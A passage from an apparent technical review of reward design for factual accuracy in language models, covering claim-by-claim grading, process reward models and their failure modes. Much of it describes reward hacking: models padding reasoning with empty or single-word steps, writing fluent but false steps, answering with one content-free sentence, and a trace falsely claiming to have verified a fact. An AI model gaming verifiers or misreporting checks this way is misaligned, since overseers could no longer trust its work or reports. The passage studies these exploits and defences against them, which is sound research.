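*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a model for medical consultations, addresses a possible conflict between avoiding false claims and giving useful medical answers. The model's developers phase in a penalty for false claims as the reward for the medical task rises from 0.75 to 0.95. A model that hasn't yet learned to reason about a case can therefore gain less reward by saying little. They also weight the claims, because they consider a penalty based on the simple share of false claims easy to exploit in long answers.

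### Using agreement when there is no source text

Most of these methods need a passage or a knowledge base to check claims against. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) proposes comparing the model's rollouts with each other instead. The method targets facts that the model can state correctly but sometimes gets wrong in the middle of a longer argument. Each step gets a higher score if it agrees with the reasoning in the other rollouts, and the weight of each comparison depends on the other rollout's outcome reward.

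In the penicillin example, the agreement score could catch the invented Edinburgh hospital if the other rollouts placed Fleming's laboratory in London. But if the model had learned that he worked in Edinburgh, most rollouts would repeat the error and still give the right year for the prize. The score would reward the error and be lower for a rollout that correctly mentioned London.

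## What happens when every claim in a long answer is graded?

A program usually can't grade a long answer by comparing it with a single reference answer, because two accurate biographies of Alexander Fleming, for example, might share only half their facts. Developers instead check the answer's claims one at a time and turn the results into a reward. In the main experiment of this kind, a model's long answers became much better supported by evidence, but the reward was based only on the answer, not on the reasoning trace.

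### From a long answer to a score

Claim-by-claim grading began as a way to evaluate models. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into atomic facts, and had people check every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to grade, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

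ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less likely to be supported than those near the beginning, so a model can raise its score by stopping early.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. For each system, the best variant of the checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score. These scores are averages over many biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. They may not cancel in the score for a single answer, which is what reinforcement learning needs. One variant came closest to the human averages for two of the systems but was worse than another variant at judging individual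 facts.

FActScore measures precision only. It doesn't penalise a biography for what it leaves out, so a biography whose only claim is supported scores 100%. It also excludes refusals. Two later methods changed which claims count and added some credit for length.

| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence | Credit for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Every atomic fact | Wikipedia | None |
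| SAFE (2024) | Every atomic fact, after rewriting vague ones and dropping those it judges irrelevant | Google Search | Up to a target number of supported claims |
| VeriScore (2024) | Only claims that evidence could confirm or refute | Google Search | Up to a target number of supported claims |

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that the earlier methods extract everything, including opinions and trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their extractor skips advice, opinions and fiction. It also reads the surrounding sentences so that it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts each claim. Annotators preferred its list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

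VeriScore takes its scoring formula from SAFE. If an answer contains $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, and the target for that kind of question is $K$, the score combines precision $P$ with an estimate of recall $R$:

$$P = \frac{F}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{F}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that models made, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 13 claims, all supported, scores 0.67. One with 40 claims, 26 of them supported, scores 0.79 despite its 14 unsupported claims.

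An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Annotators compared 320 claims with search results, which supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one "unsupported" category because contradictions were so rare. Some inconclusive claims link two well-documented facts in a way that no search result does, such as the claim that a particular victory secured an athlete's reputation. A reward based on VeriScore therefore favours claims that a web search can easily confirm, which aren't always the same as the true ones.

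### How claim scores entered training

An early training method used human labels instead of an automatic pipeline. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark three kinds of fault in paragraph-length answers: irrelevant text, claims that the supplied passages didn't support, and missing information. They trained a reward model for each kind of fault. The factuality model gave a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each sentence.

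The factuality model itself classified 74.9% of sentences as free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training on one overall preference score, and 81.6% after training on the three separate rewards. Human annotators found the same ranking. The three rewards also limited each other's effects. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, they became about 23% shorter, and the model tended to answer without using the passages, which led to many fabrications.

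Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used no human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore, and paired them, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In a second version, they scored claims by the model's own confidence instead of checking them against Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and scored the claim by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

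Ordinary DPO treats an answer as a unit, so it has the same weakness as an outcome reward. If penicillin rollout A were the preferred answer in a pair, DPO would make its invented Edinburgh hospital more likely along with its true sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, address this by leaving some sentences out of the calculation. DPO compares two sums, one for each answer:

$$\sum_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

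Each term measures how much more likely sentence $s_i$ is now than under the reference model. Mask-DPO keeps only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. It would therefore neither directly encourage the Edinburgh sentence nor penalise it, whereas FSPO's sign flip does penalise it.

The table shows the average number of facts per answer before and after training, as counted by FActScore.

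| Method and test | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, FActScore pairs, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Tian and colleagues, FActScore pairs, medical questions | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Tian and colleagues, confidence pairs, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Gu and colleagues, Mask-DPO, biographies | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |

Training on FActScore pairs produced more correct facts and fewer errors. Mask-DPO halved the errors but also removed more than a quarter of the correct facts, so part of its improvement came from saying less. The rows come from different models (Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and different sets of people, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

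The reported gain depends heavily on the grader. The annotation model that selected Mask-DPO's training pairs also graded answers on a related test set, and the share of sentences it judged correct rose from 49.19% before training to 77.53% after. To check for reward hacking, Gu and colleagues also graded answers to the same questions with FActScore, and the share of facts judged correct rose from 19.43% to 25.56%. Mask-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on both measures, by 9 points on the first but only 2 on the second.

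Tian and colleagues also had people check the facts. For biographies by a Llama-1 model, human ratings of accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about as much as the automatic FActScore ratings. For medical questions, human ratings rose by 18 points and FActScore's by 27, so the automatic score overstated a real improvement.

These methods can reduce a model's general usefulness. In *FLAME* (2024), applying factuality training only to instructions that ask for facts raised the win rate on a general instruction-following test from 46.8% to 51.7%, but lowered the share of supported facts in biographies from 46.8% to 45.0%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses a related conflict, in which people prefer the less factual of two answers, and uses a factual-or-not label to correct such pairs.

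### A reward for support, detail and relevance

Preference training of this kind learns from a fixed set of answers. GRPO generates new answers throughout training, so training has to wait while their claims are checked. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta made this practical in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, a revision of a 2025 paper) by speeding up VeriScore, which originally takes about two minutes per answer. They batched the language model requests that extract and verify an answer's claims and ran the web searches in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

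Sampling four rollouts for each of about 4,000 prompts produced about 16,000 answers. Checking them one after another would take about 22 days at VeriScore's original speed and 22 hours with the faster system, which needed 32 high-end GPUs just for checking claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also presents a faster metric based on VeriScore.

If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its reward is

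$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer beats the reference answer}]$$

The first term is roughly the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when there are no claims. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. For the third, the model as it was before training writes its own answer and judges which of the two answers is better. It is told to ignore factual accuracy. Output in the wrong format gets −1.

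Suppose a model produces three answers to a question. The first makes one claim, which is true, and loses to the reference answer. The second makes 50 relevant claims, 40 of them supported, and beats the reference. The third makes 50 supported claims about a different subject and loses. The table uses three settings that Chen and colleagues tested, all with $\mu = 0.1$.

| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | $\log(1+F)$ | Reward, $\lambda=0$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.1$ |
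|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 40 of 50 supported, relevant | 0.78 | 3.71 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 50 of 50 supported, irrelevant | 0.98 | 3.93 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

The irrelevant answer gets the highest reward in every setting because the 0.1 bonus for relevance is smaller than the 0.2 difference in the first term. The bonus can still discourage drift during training if changing the subject usually raises precision by less than 0.1, but the formula doesn't rule out the exploit.

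The formula also determines when adding another claim is worthwhile. If a new claim has probability $q$ of being supported, the first term changes from $F/(T+1)$ to an expected $(F+q)/(T+2)$, which is an increase only if $q$ is greater than $F/(T+1)$. For the answer with 40 of 50 claims supported, an extra claim therefore needs a 78% chance of support when $\lambda$ is 0. The threshold falls to 77% when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 70% when it is 0.1. A larger detail term therefore encourages the model to include facts it's less sure of.

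GRPO then converts the rewards to advantages, here without dividing by the standard deviation. If the three answers were the whole group and $\lambda$ were 0, their advantages would be −0.29, +0.10 and +0.19. As under KnowRL, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the ten unsupported claims in the second answer would also get +0.10.

### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples, each the best-supported of ten sampled answers to a prompt. Starting from that fine-tuned model, they trained one version with DPO and others with GRPO under different rewards. The table shows average results across six sets of questions requiring long factual answers. Precision is the share of claims that VeriScore rated as supported, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the answer above the original model's.

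| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| **GRPO: precision and relevance** | **68.1%** | **29.0** | **54.4%** |
| GRPO: all three terms, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
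| GRPO: all three terms, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The bold row shows the main model. Its unsupported claims fell from 55.0% of all claims to 31.9%, the paper's headline 23.1-point reduction in hallucination rate. It also made 23% more supported claims per answer. This increase didn't come from the detail term, because the main model used $\lambda = 0$.

Fine-tuning on the best-supported answers accounted for 10.9 of the 23.1 points, and reinforcement learning for the other 12.2. Precision improved most on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, rising from 22.2% to 54.8%. On biographies it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half the claims in an average biography still lacked support.

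DPO achieved almost the same precision as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers much less often. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DPO, because Chen and colleagues chose its training pairs for a large difference in precision and a similar length, without considering relevance. GRPO with the precision reward alone, a fairer comparison, still did better than DPO on all three measures, but its win rate was about 6 points higher than DPO's, compared with 17 points for the main model. Much of the main model's advantage in general quality therefore seems to come from rewarding relevance.

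Training a model with GRPO on relevance alone would have helped isolate the effect of checking claims. Without that comparison, some of the gain in precision could come from further training on factual questions, though a relevance judge that ignores accuracy seems unlikely to have produced most of it.

To help keep training and evaluation separate, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and check claims for the training reward, and the smaller specialised models released with VeriScore for the final tests. But both methods check claims against web search results, so the trained model could have improved its scores on both by choosing claims that are easy to look up. Chen and colleagues did not have humans check the answers, citing the cost. Tian and colleagues' human ratings make it more plausible that such gains are real, but they come from a different model and training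 method.

The paper also tested existing reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. This extends the pattern in Li and Ng's pilot study to long answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed mainly at mathematics and code lowered the precision, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

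### How models exploited a reward for precision

Chen and colleagues report that optimising only for factuality made the model's answers much shorter and less detailed. An answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct facts and no mistakes, but it is far easier to produce.

The results table doesn't show this collapse. With the precision reward alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The smoothing term, the added 1 in $F/(T+1)$, may explain the difference. With it, an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.50, while an answer with ten claims, each 95% likely to be supported, averages 0.86. The reward labeled precision alone therefore already penalizes very short answers.

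Rewarding detail as well as precision encouraged the model to take another shortcut by filling answers with loosely related facts. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on both precision and detail. The same problem appears in the table, where adding the detail term to the precision reward produced the highest precision (74.5%) and the lowest win rate (36.9%). Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant.

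The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but increasing the weight on detail to 0.1 lowered it again, to 45.7%. The model trained with that weight made 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but GPT-4o still preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not.

An all-or-nothing reward creates a stronger incentive to say little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a long answer gets 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of support, an answer with 50 claims passes about 8% of the time and one with five claims passes 77%. An answer with only some additional information loses 0.1, so the five-claim answer would still have a much higher expected reward. The rule makes more sense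 for a model that is almost always right, or for uses where one false claim spoils the whole answer.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes a method for long answers that takes the model's confidence into account. Its baselines include Chen and colleagues' reward and a binary reward based on retrieved evidence.

### The trace remains ungraded

Chen and colleagues extract claims only from the final answer, and their relevance judge compares only answers, so the reward doesn't directly depend on whether anything in the trace is true. But GRPO also applies the resulting advantage to the trace's tokens, so a false statement that doesn't appear in the answer can still become more likely, as the Edinburgh sentence did under an outcome reward.

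Some false statements in a trace may be useful. A model can write down a possible date, flag it as uncertain, and leave it out of the answer. This happens several times in the two sample traces that Chen and colleagues wrote to start the process. Penalising every wrong guess might make the model less likely to consider doubtful facts before choosing what to include.

Other statements have no such justification. In one example from the paper, a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a founder and a number of annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out of its answer, but in its trace it gave the hospital's address and wrote that this should be correct, "as I've verified it before". It had no search tool, and the trace contains no earlier check of the address. The model probably learned this phrasing from the fine-tuning examples. The prompt used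 to produce them included an instruction to double-check details, and its sample traces include dates marked correct with no check shown.

Chen and colleagues analysed the traces for strategy and helpfulness, but didn't check whether they were true. They had a language model list the reasoning strategies, and the most common included synthesis, summarisation and comparison. The same model rated how much each trace helped the answer and gave almost all of them 9 out of 10. They left these ratings out of their main results because the model may not have been able to judge helpfulness reliably. The experiment is good evidence that grading claims improves the answer, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning became more truthful.

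Rewarding the trace can change how it is written. On puzzle-like tasks, Yu and colleagues added rewards for the trace's causal importance or for whether another model could recover the answer from it. More traces then contained concrete steps and explicit calculations, and their wording became less varied. Concrete steps and explicit calculations make a trace easier to check, but they can still be false.

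Some 2026 methods reward both the answer and the truthfulness of the trace. *FARCA* (2026) gives +1 or −1 for the answer, the same for the format, and adds the average support for the checkable facts in the trace, weighted by reliability. This reward resembles KnowRL's but gives no extra credit for refusing. Pham and colleagues train some models only on how closely their answers match a reference. Other models also get a grade for each step from a small verifier trained on the team's labelled traces. Comparing the two groups can isolate the effect of the step grades.

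Both methods need a reference answer, so neither applies directly to an open-ended biography. A comparable test for long answers would train one model by grading the claims in its answers, and another by grading the claims in both its answers and its reasoning traces. People would then have to check the traces for false statements, including false claims to have verified something.

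## How do models learn to satisfy a verifier with empty or false steps?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It becomes possible when a verifier gives the same score to steps of different quality, such as a sound argument and an invented one. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The exploits researchers have observed with step scores fall into four groups.

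| Exploit | Example in the penicillin question | What the verifier overlooks | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but false steps | "By the usual seventeen-year rule, the prize followed in 1945." | The rule doesn't exist | Retrain the verifier, or judge results with a second one |
| Repetition | "Fleming discovered penicillin. So the discoverer was Fleming." | An earlier step already made the point | Limit the total reward, or use the lowest step score |
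| True but empty steps | "The question is about the discoverer of penicillin." | The step does no work | Penalise redundancy |
| No claims at all | "Let's think about this carefully." | The model hasn't attempted an answer | Make the reward depend on the final answer |

### Fluent steps that are false

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a PRM's scores as the only reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates a solution's chance of success. In that run, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

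To measure how much of the gain came from wording, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam and kept the mathematics unchanged. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = 0.43$$

This is the source of the paper's claim that 43% of the gain was stylistic. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't necessarily a gain in reasoning, because rephrasing keeps the order of the steps and any false claims in them. A wrong argument with an attractive structure therefore keeps most of its score. The 43% could also be slightly too high, because rephrasing might lower the score of any solution. In a separate test, rephrasing lowered scores from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, but the training run used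 the smaller version.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for similar habits in a model trained on the product of a PRM's step scores. The model's high-scoring wrong solutions were generally longer than its other wrong solutions, had more steps, and overused certain stylistic and structural words.

The AIME experiment was close to a worst case because a model this small solves almost none of these problems, which left hardly any right solutions for a reward to reinforce. An outcome reward would probably have left accuracy near zero too, so the rising score is more informative than the flat accuracy. PRM scores are also least reliable on difficult problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that a PRM's scores separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH-500, a 500-problem test of competition mathematics, but much less well on two harder sets. The choice of PRM also mattered. When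 Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, the search worked far better against the small Skywork PRM than against either of the 7-billion-parameter ones.

### Are process reward models only "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues altered solutions or questions in controlled ways and recorded how the scores from two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a Skywork PRM, changed. They conclude that current PRMs function as "fluency detectors" rather than as verifiers of reasoning, but their measurements fit that description poorly for one of the two. The table gives the average changes for each.

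| Alteration | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM's scores changed sharply when the alterations introduced unfounded assumptions or numbers that no longer matched. A verifier that measured only fluency would barely change its scores for any of these alterations, because the solutions read as smoothly as before.

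Another possible reason the Skywork PRM reacts weakly to unfounded assumptions is that it estimates the chance of a right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a solution about remainders gains the line "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and then continues as before. If the rest of the calculation still works, the added line hardly changes that chance. The same weakness lets the invented Edinburgh hospital through. The researchers also took the last step's score from the Skywork PRM but the lowest step's score from the Qwen PRM, so an early fault counts fully for Qwen but may not count at all for Skywork. Using the lowest score for both would have been a fairer test.

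The results for substituted questions are unreliable because the paper's text and table contradict each other. The text describes the Skywork PRM as reliably penalising the mismatch, with score drops clustered around 0.8, and the Qwen PRM as largely failing to detect it. The averages in the table show the opposite pattern. The text and table can't describe the same data, because Skywork's average drop of 0.20, with the reported standard deviation of 0.25, allows at most 15% of its drops to reach 0.8.

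Even the Qwen PRM, whose scores fell sharply on average in response to unfounded assumptions, misses enough of them that a model could learn to exploit it during training. Its scores tended either to collapse or to stay almost the same. If every drop were exactly 1 or 0, an average drop of 0.78 would mean that 22% of the assumptions went unpunished. If each of eight rollouts contained one such assumption and the misses were independent, there would be an 86% chance that at least one went unpunished, and GRPO would favour the rollouts where that happened.

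Consistency is a better description than fluency of what reward models reward. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it answers the question. To test this, they had reward models choose among several solutions to each problem, with and without the question. The table shows the average percentage of right answers on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama PRM chose among eight from a 1-billion-parameter general model.

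| What the PRM read | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| The solution alone | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| The wrong question and the solution | 65.4 | 64.7 | 23.2 |
| No PRM, one solution per problem | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Removing the question barely hurt the Skywork PRMs' performance, which is less surprising given that all the candidates were attempts at the same problem and a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. Supplying the wrong question did much more harm. It removed nearly all of the larger Skywork PRM's benefit and made the Llama PRM worse than no selection, so these verifiers do use a question when they have one. The test also had no candidates that correctly solved a different, easier problem, though a model might learn to write such solutions during training.

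Consistency is a weak protection against fabrication because a model can invent a hospital in Edinburgh and mention it the same way throughout the trace.

### Padding a trace when step scores add up

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can raise it by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of comparing rollouts. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step could earn up to 1 more point from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

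When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers". The first five steps contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each, for a total of 4.78, almost as much as a right answer. As its outputs grew longer, the model wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score made another step worthwhile. The total reward for this solution was 146.

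Gao and colleagues tried several ways to keep the step scores without this incentive. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% |
| Right answer and summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Right answer and normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
| Right answer and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
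| Right answer and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Right answer and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Right answer and step scores with both | 31.44% |

Every training run had an outcome reward, so including one doesn't prevent padding when the step scores can outweigh it. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse, and developers who checked after two passes would have found nothing wrong.

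Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a step scoring 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scoring 0.13 gets -0.37. Extra steps can no longer increase the total reward, and those scoring below the threshold reduce it.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step earns no step reward, because the answer reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, so a step gets no additional credit for what comes after it. The total for the trace is therefore the first step's score, however many steps the model adds.

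In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, the two methods together prevented the collapse but beat the outcome reward alone by less than a point, so their main benefit was to keep the step scores from doing harm. When Gao and colleagues added both methods to the outcome reward for six models, accuracy improved on nearly every measure, with one exception for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

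Simpler defences based on length did not remove the incentive to pad solutions. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and repeated a step or sentence, or added nonsense steps at the end. With a fixed penalty per step, the padded solutions could still score higher than the originals whenever the repeated step's reward exceeded the penalty. Dividing the reward by length also failed when the model repeated the last sentence often enough, presumably because copies of a high-scoring sentence raise the average.

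Cheng and colleagues reported a similar failure with PURE, their method for training on the lowest step score. When they summed the step scores instead, the model learned to write only high-scoring planning steps and never solved the problem. With a sum, the range of possible rewards grows with the number of steps. The minimum stays within the range of a single score, so the model can't raise its reward by adding more high-scoring steps.

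### True sentences that add nothing

Limiting the total is less useful when each sentence earns its own reward, as in FaithRL, the method for answering questions from a supplied text. Nie and colleagues print a training trace in which the model is asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier. The model names the two directors repeatedly and states more than a dozen times that one piece of information "aligns" with another. It gives 1921 and 1955 as the relevant years but never compares them.

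FaithRL's advantage formula encourages such sentences. A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the tokens in the group. If that average is 0.4 and a faithful sentence earns 1, each of its tokens gets +0.6, whether the sentence compares the two birth years or repeats who directed *Codine*.

The redundancy penalty reduces the reward by 0.2 for each near-copy of the same earlier sentence. With the same average, the first copy gets +0.4, the second +0.2, the third 0 and the fourth −0.2. The model can therefore repeat a sentence a few times before training discourages it. It could also restate ten different sentences once each and lose only 0.2 on each copy. FaithRL counts two sentences as near-copies only if their embedding similarity is above 0.9, so a sufficiently different paraphrase avoids the penalty.

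In the ablation, removing the redundancy penalty lowered the distilled model's answer faithfulness by only about 2 points on average. Faithfulness fell from 75.02% to 70.54% on TriviaQA but rose slightly on SQuAD, which has simpler questions about a passage. Repeated runs typically differed by about a point, so the average effect is real but small at best. Removing the separate penalty for repeated word sequences lowered faithfulness by almost 6 points, and the model then tended to get stuck repeating itself.

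A redundancy penalty can also penalize legitimate reasoning, because a long argument often must repeat an earlier fact. Nie and colleagues first compared each sentence with all the earlier ones and added a penalty for every close match. Among responses of more than 500 tokens that triggered a penalty, 71% received a larger penalty under this rule than under the final version, which matches each sentence only with its closest predecessor. The final version also gave better results.

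### Writing nothing that could be wrong

Tiwari and colleagues' second training run used the Qwen PRM, which looks for the first error in a solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The PRM's score for that sentence is defensible because the sentence contains no mathematical error, and a more accurate error detector would give it the same score. The mistake was to reward only the absence of errors. Rewarding only precision has the same problem, since a biography with a single correct fact would get a perfect score.

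This run used the lowest step score as the reward, which doesn't prevent empty answers and may even encourage them. If each step of a real attempt has an independent 95% chance of passing, a ten-step solution avoids a low score about 60% of the time, while a single empty sentence nearly always does. Once every rollout consists of that sentence, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO provides no training signal for returning to real attempts.

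According to Tiwari and colleagues, the Qwen PRM encourages empty caution, while Skywork's encourages elaborate but flawed reasoning. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the same Qwen PRM, it exploited the PRM by writing longer solutions with more steps. They used different problems and multiplied the step scores instead of taking the minimum. The exploit a model learns evidently depends on the rest of the training setup as well as the verifier.

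### Letting the final answer decide

Checking the final answer is the most direct defence against empty steps, because they can't solve a problem. Gao and colleagues' results show that adding a few points to the total reward for a correct answer is not enough. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the outcome reward to every step's score, at several weights, and found no consistent improvement. Their method, VeriGate, instead keeps the two rewards separate and uses step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong.

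The gate prevented nearly all the damage from optimising the product of the step scores. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.20% after training on that product for every problem, 39.60% with the gate and 39.80% with an ordinary outcome reward. MATH-500 is much easier than the AIME, so these results also show that optimising step scores can hurt a model on problems it could otherwise solve.

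The exception was training only on problems where every attempt had failed. During this training, the step scores rose quickly but the rate of right answers hardly changed, which Agrawal and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. Even so, the model trained on the product was more accurate on the benchmarks than the one trained on outcomes, so a flawed signal can apparently still improve accuracy more than having no signal.

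FaithRL uses the answer in the opposite way, grading sentences individually only when the answer is right. A model that writes no reasoning then gets no reward unless it can answer correctly without it. But this rule doesn't prevent the fabrication that an outcome reward misses. If the model correctly answers 1945 and the verifier overlooks the invented hospital, the sentence containing it gets full credit.

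### Retraining the verifier or adding a second one

If a verifier mistakes false steps for true ones, it needs to be improved. Tiwari and colleagues recommend training PRMs on altered solutions like those in their tests, but did not try this. Such training would cover only the kinds of error that researchers thought to include, and a model in training may find others. Labelling the trained model's own high-scoring mistakes would more directly target the errors that the PRM currently rewards. Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for their human labellers in a similar way, though they used the resulting PRM only to select among a model's solutions.

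Updating the verifier throughout training does not guarantee that it will catch empty or false steps either. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its verifier often adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. If the labels used for retraining come from sampled continuations, a false step that still allows a correct final answer will keep passing, however often the developers retrain the verifier.

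A verifier's score on an error-finding test is also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model using the product of the Math-Shepherd PRM's step scores, it reached 36.20% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 14.20% using the Qwen PRM. Yet PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels are much worse than Qwen's at locating errors. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that developers should test a PRM by training a small model against it, as Tiwari and colleagues recommend.

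Judging the results with a separate verifier can reveal an exploit, though it doesn't prevent one. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, the product-trained model scored higher than VeriGate's model on the PRM used in training but lower on a second PRM, which exposed the exploit.

The second verifier needs to have different weaknesses from the first. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the Skywork and Llama PRMs both ranked solutions nearly as well without the question as with it, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a solution answered the right problem. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs that fail in different ways but did not test a combination. Using the Qwen and Skywork PRMs together might catch more exploits than using either alone, but they would still miss a fabricated detail that the Qwen PRM accepts and that doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

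## Why do some developers avoid grading the reasoning trace in training?

DeepSeek did not use learned graders in its reasoning training because it expected the model to exploit them. OpenAI avoids grading the trace because it wants to use the trace as evidence of what the model is doing. A better verifier could address DeepSeek's concern but not necessarily OpenAI's, since even an accurate grader can change what a model writes in its trace.

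### DeepSeek's case against learned graders

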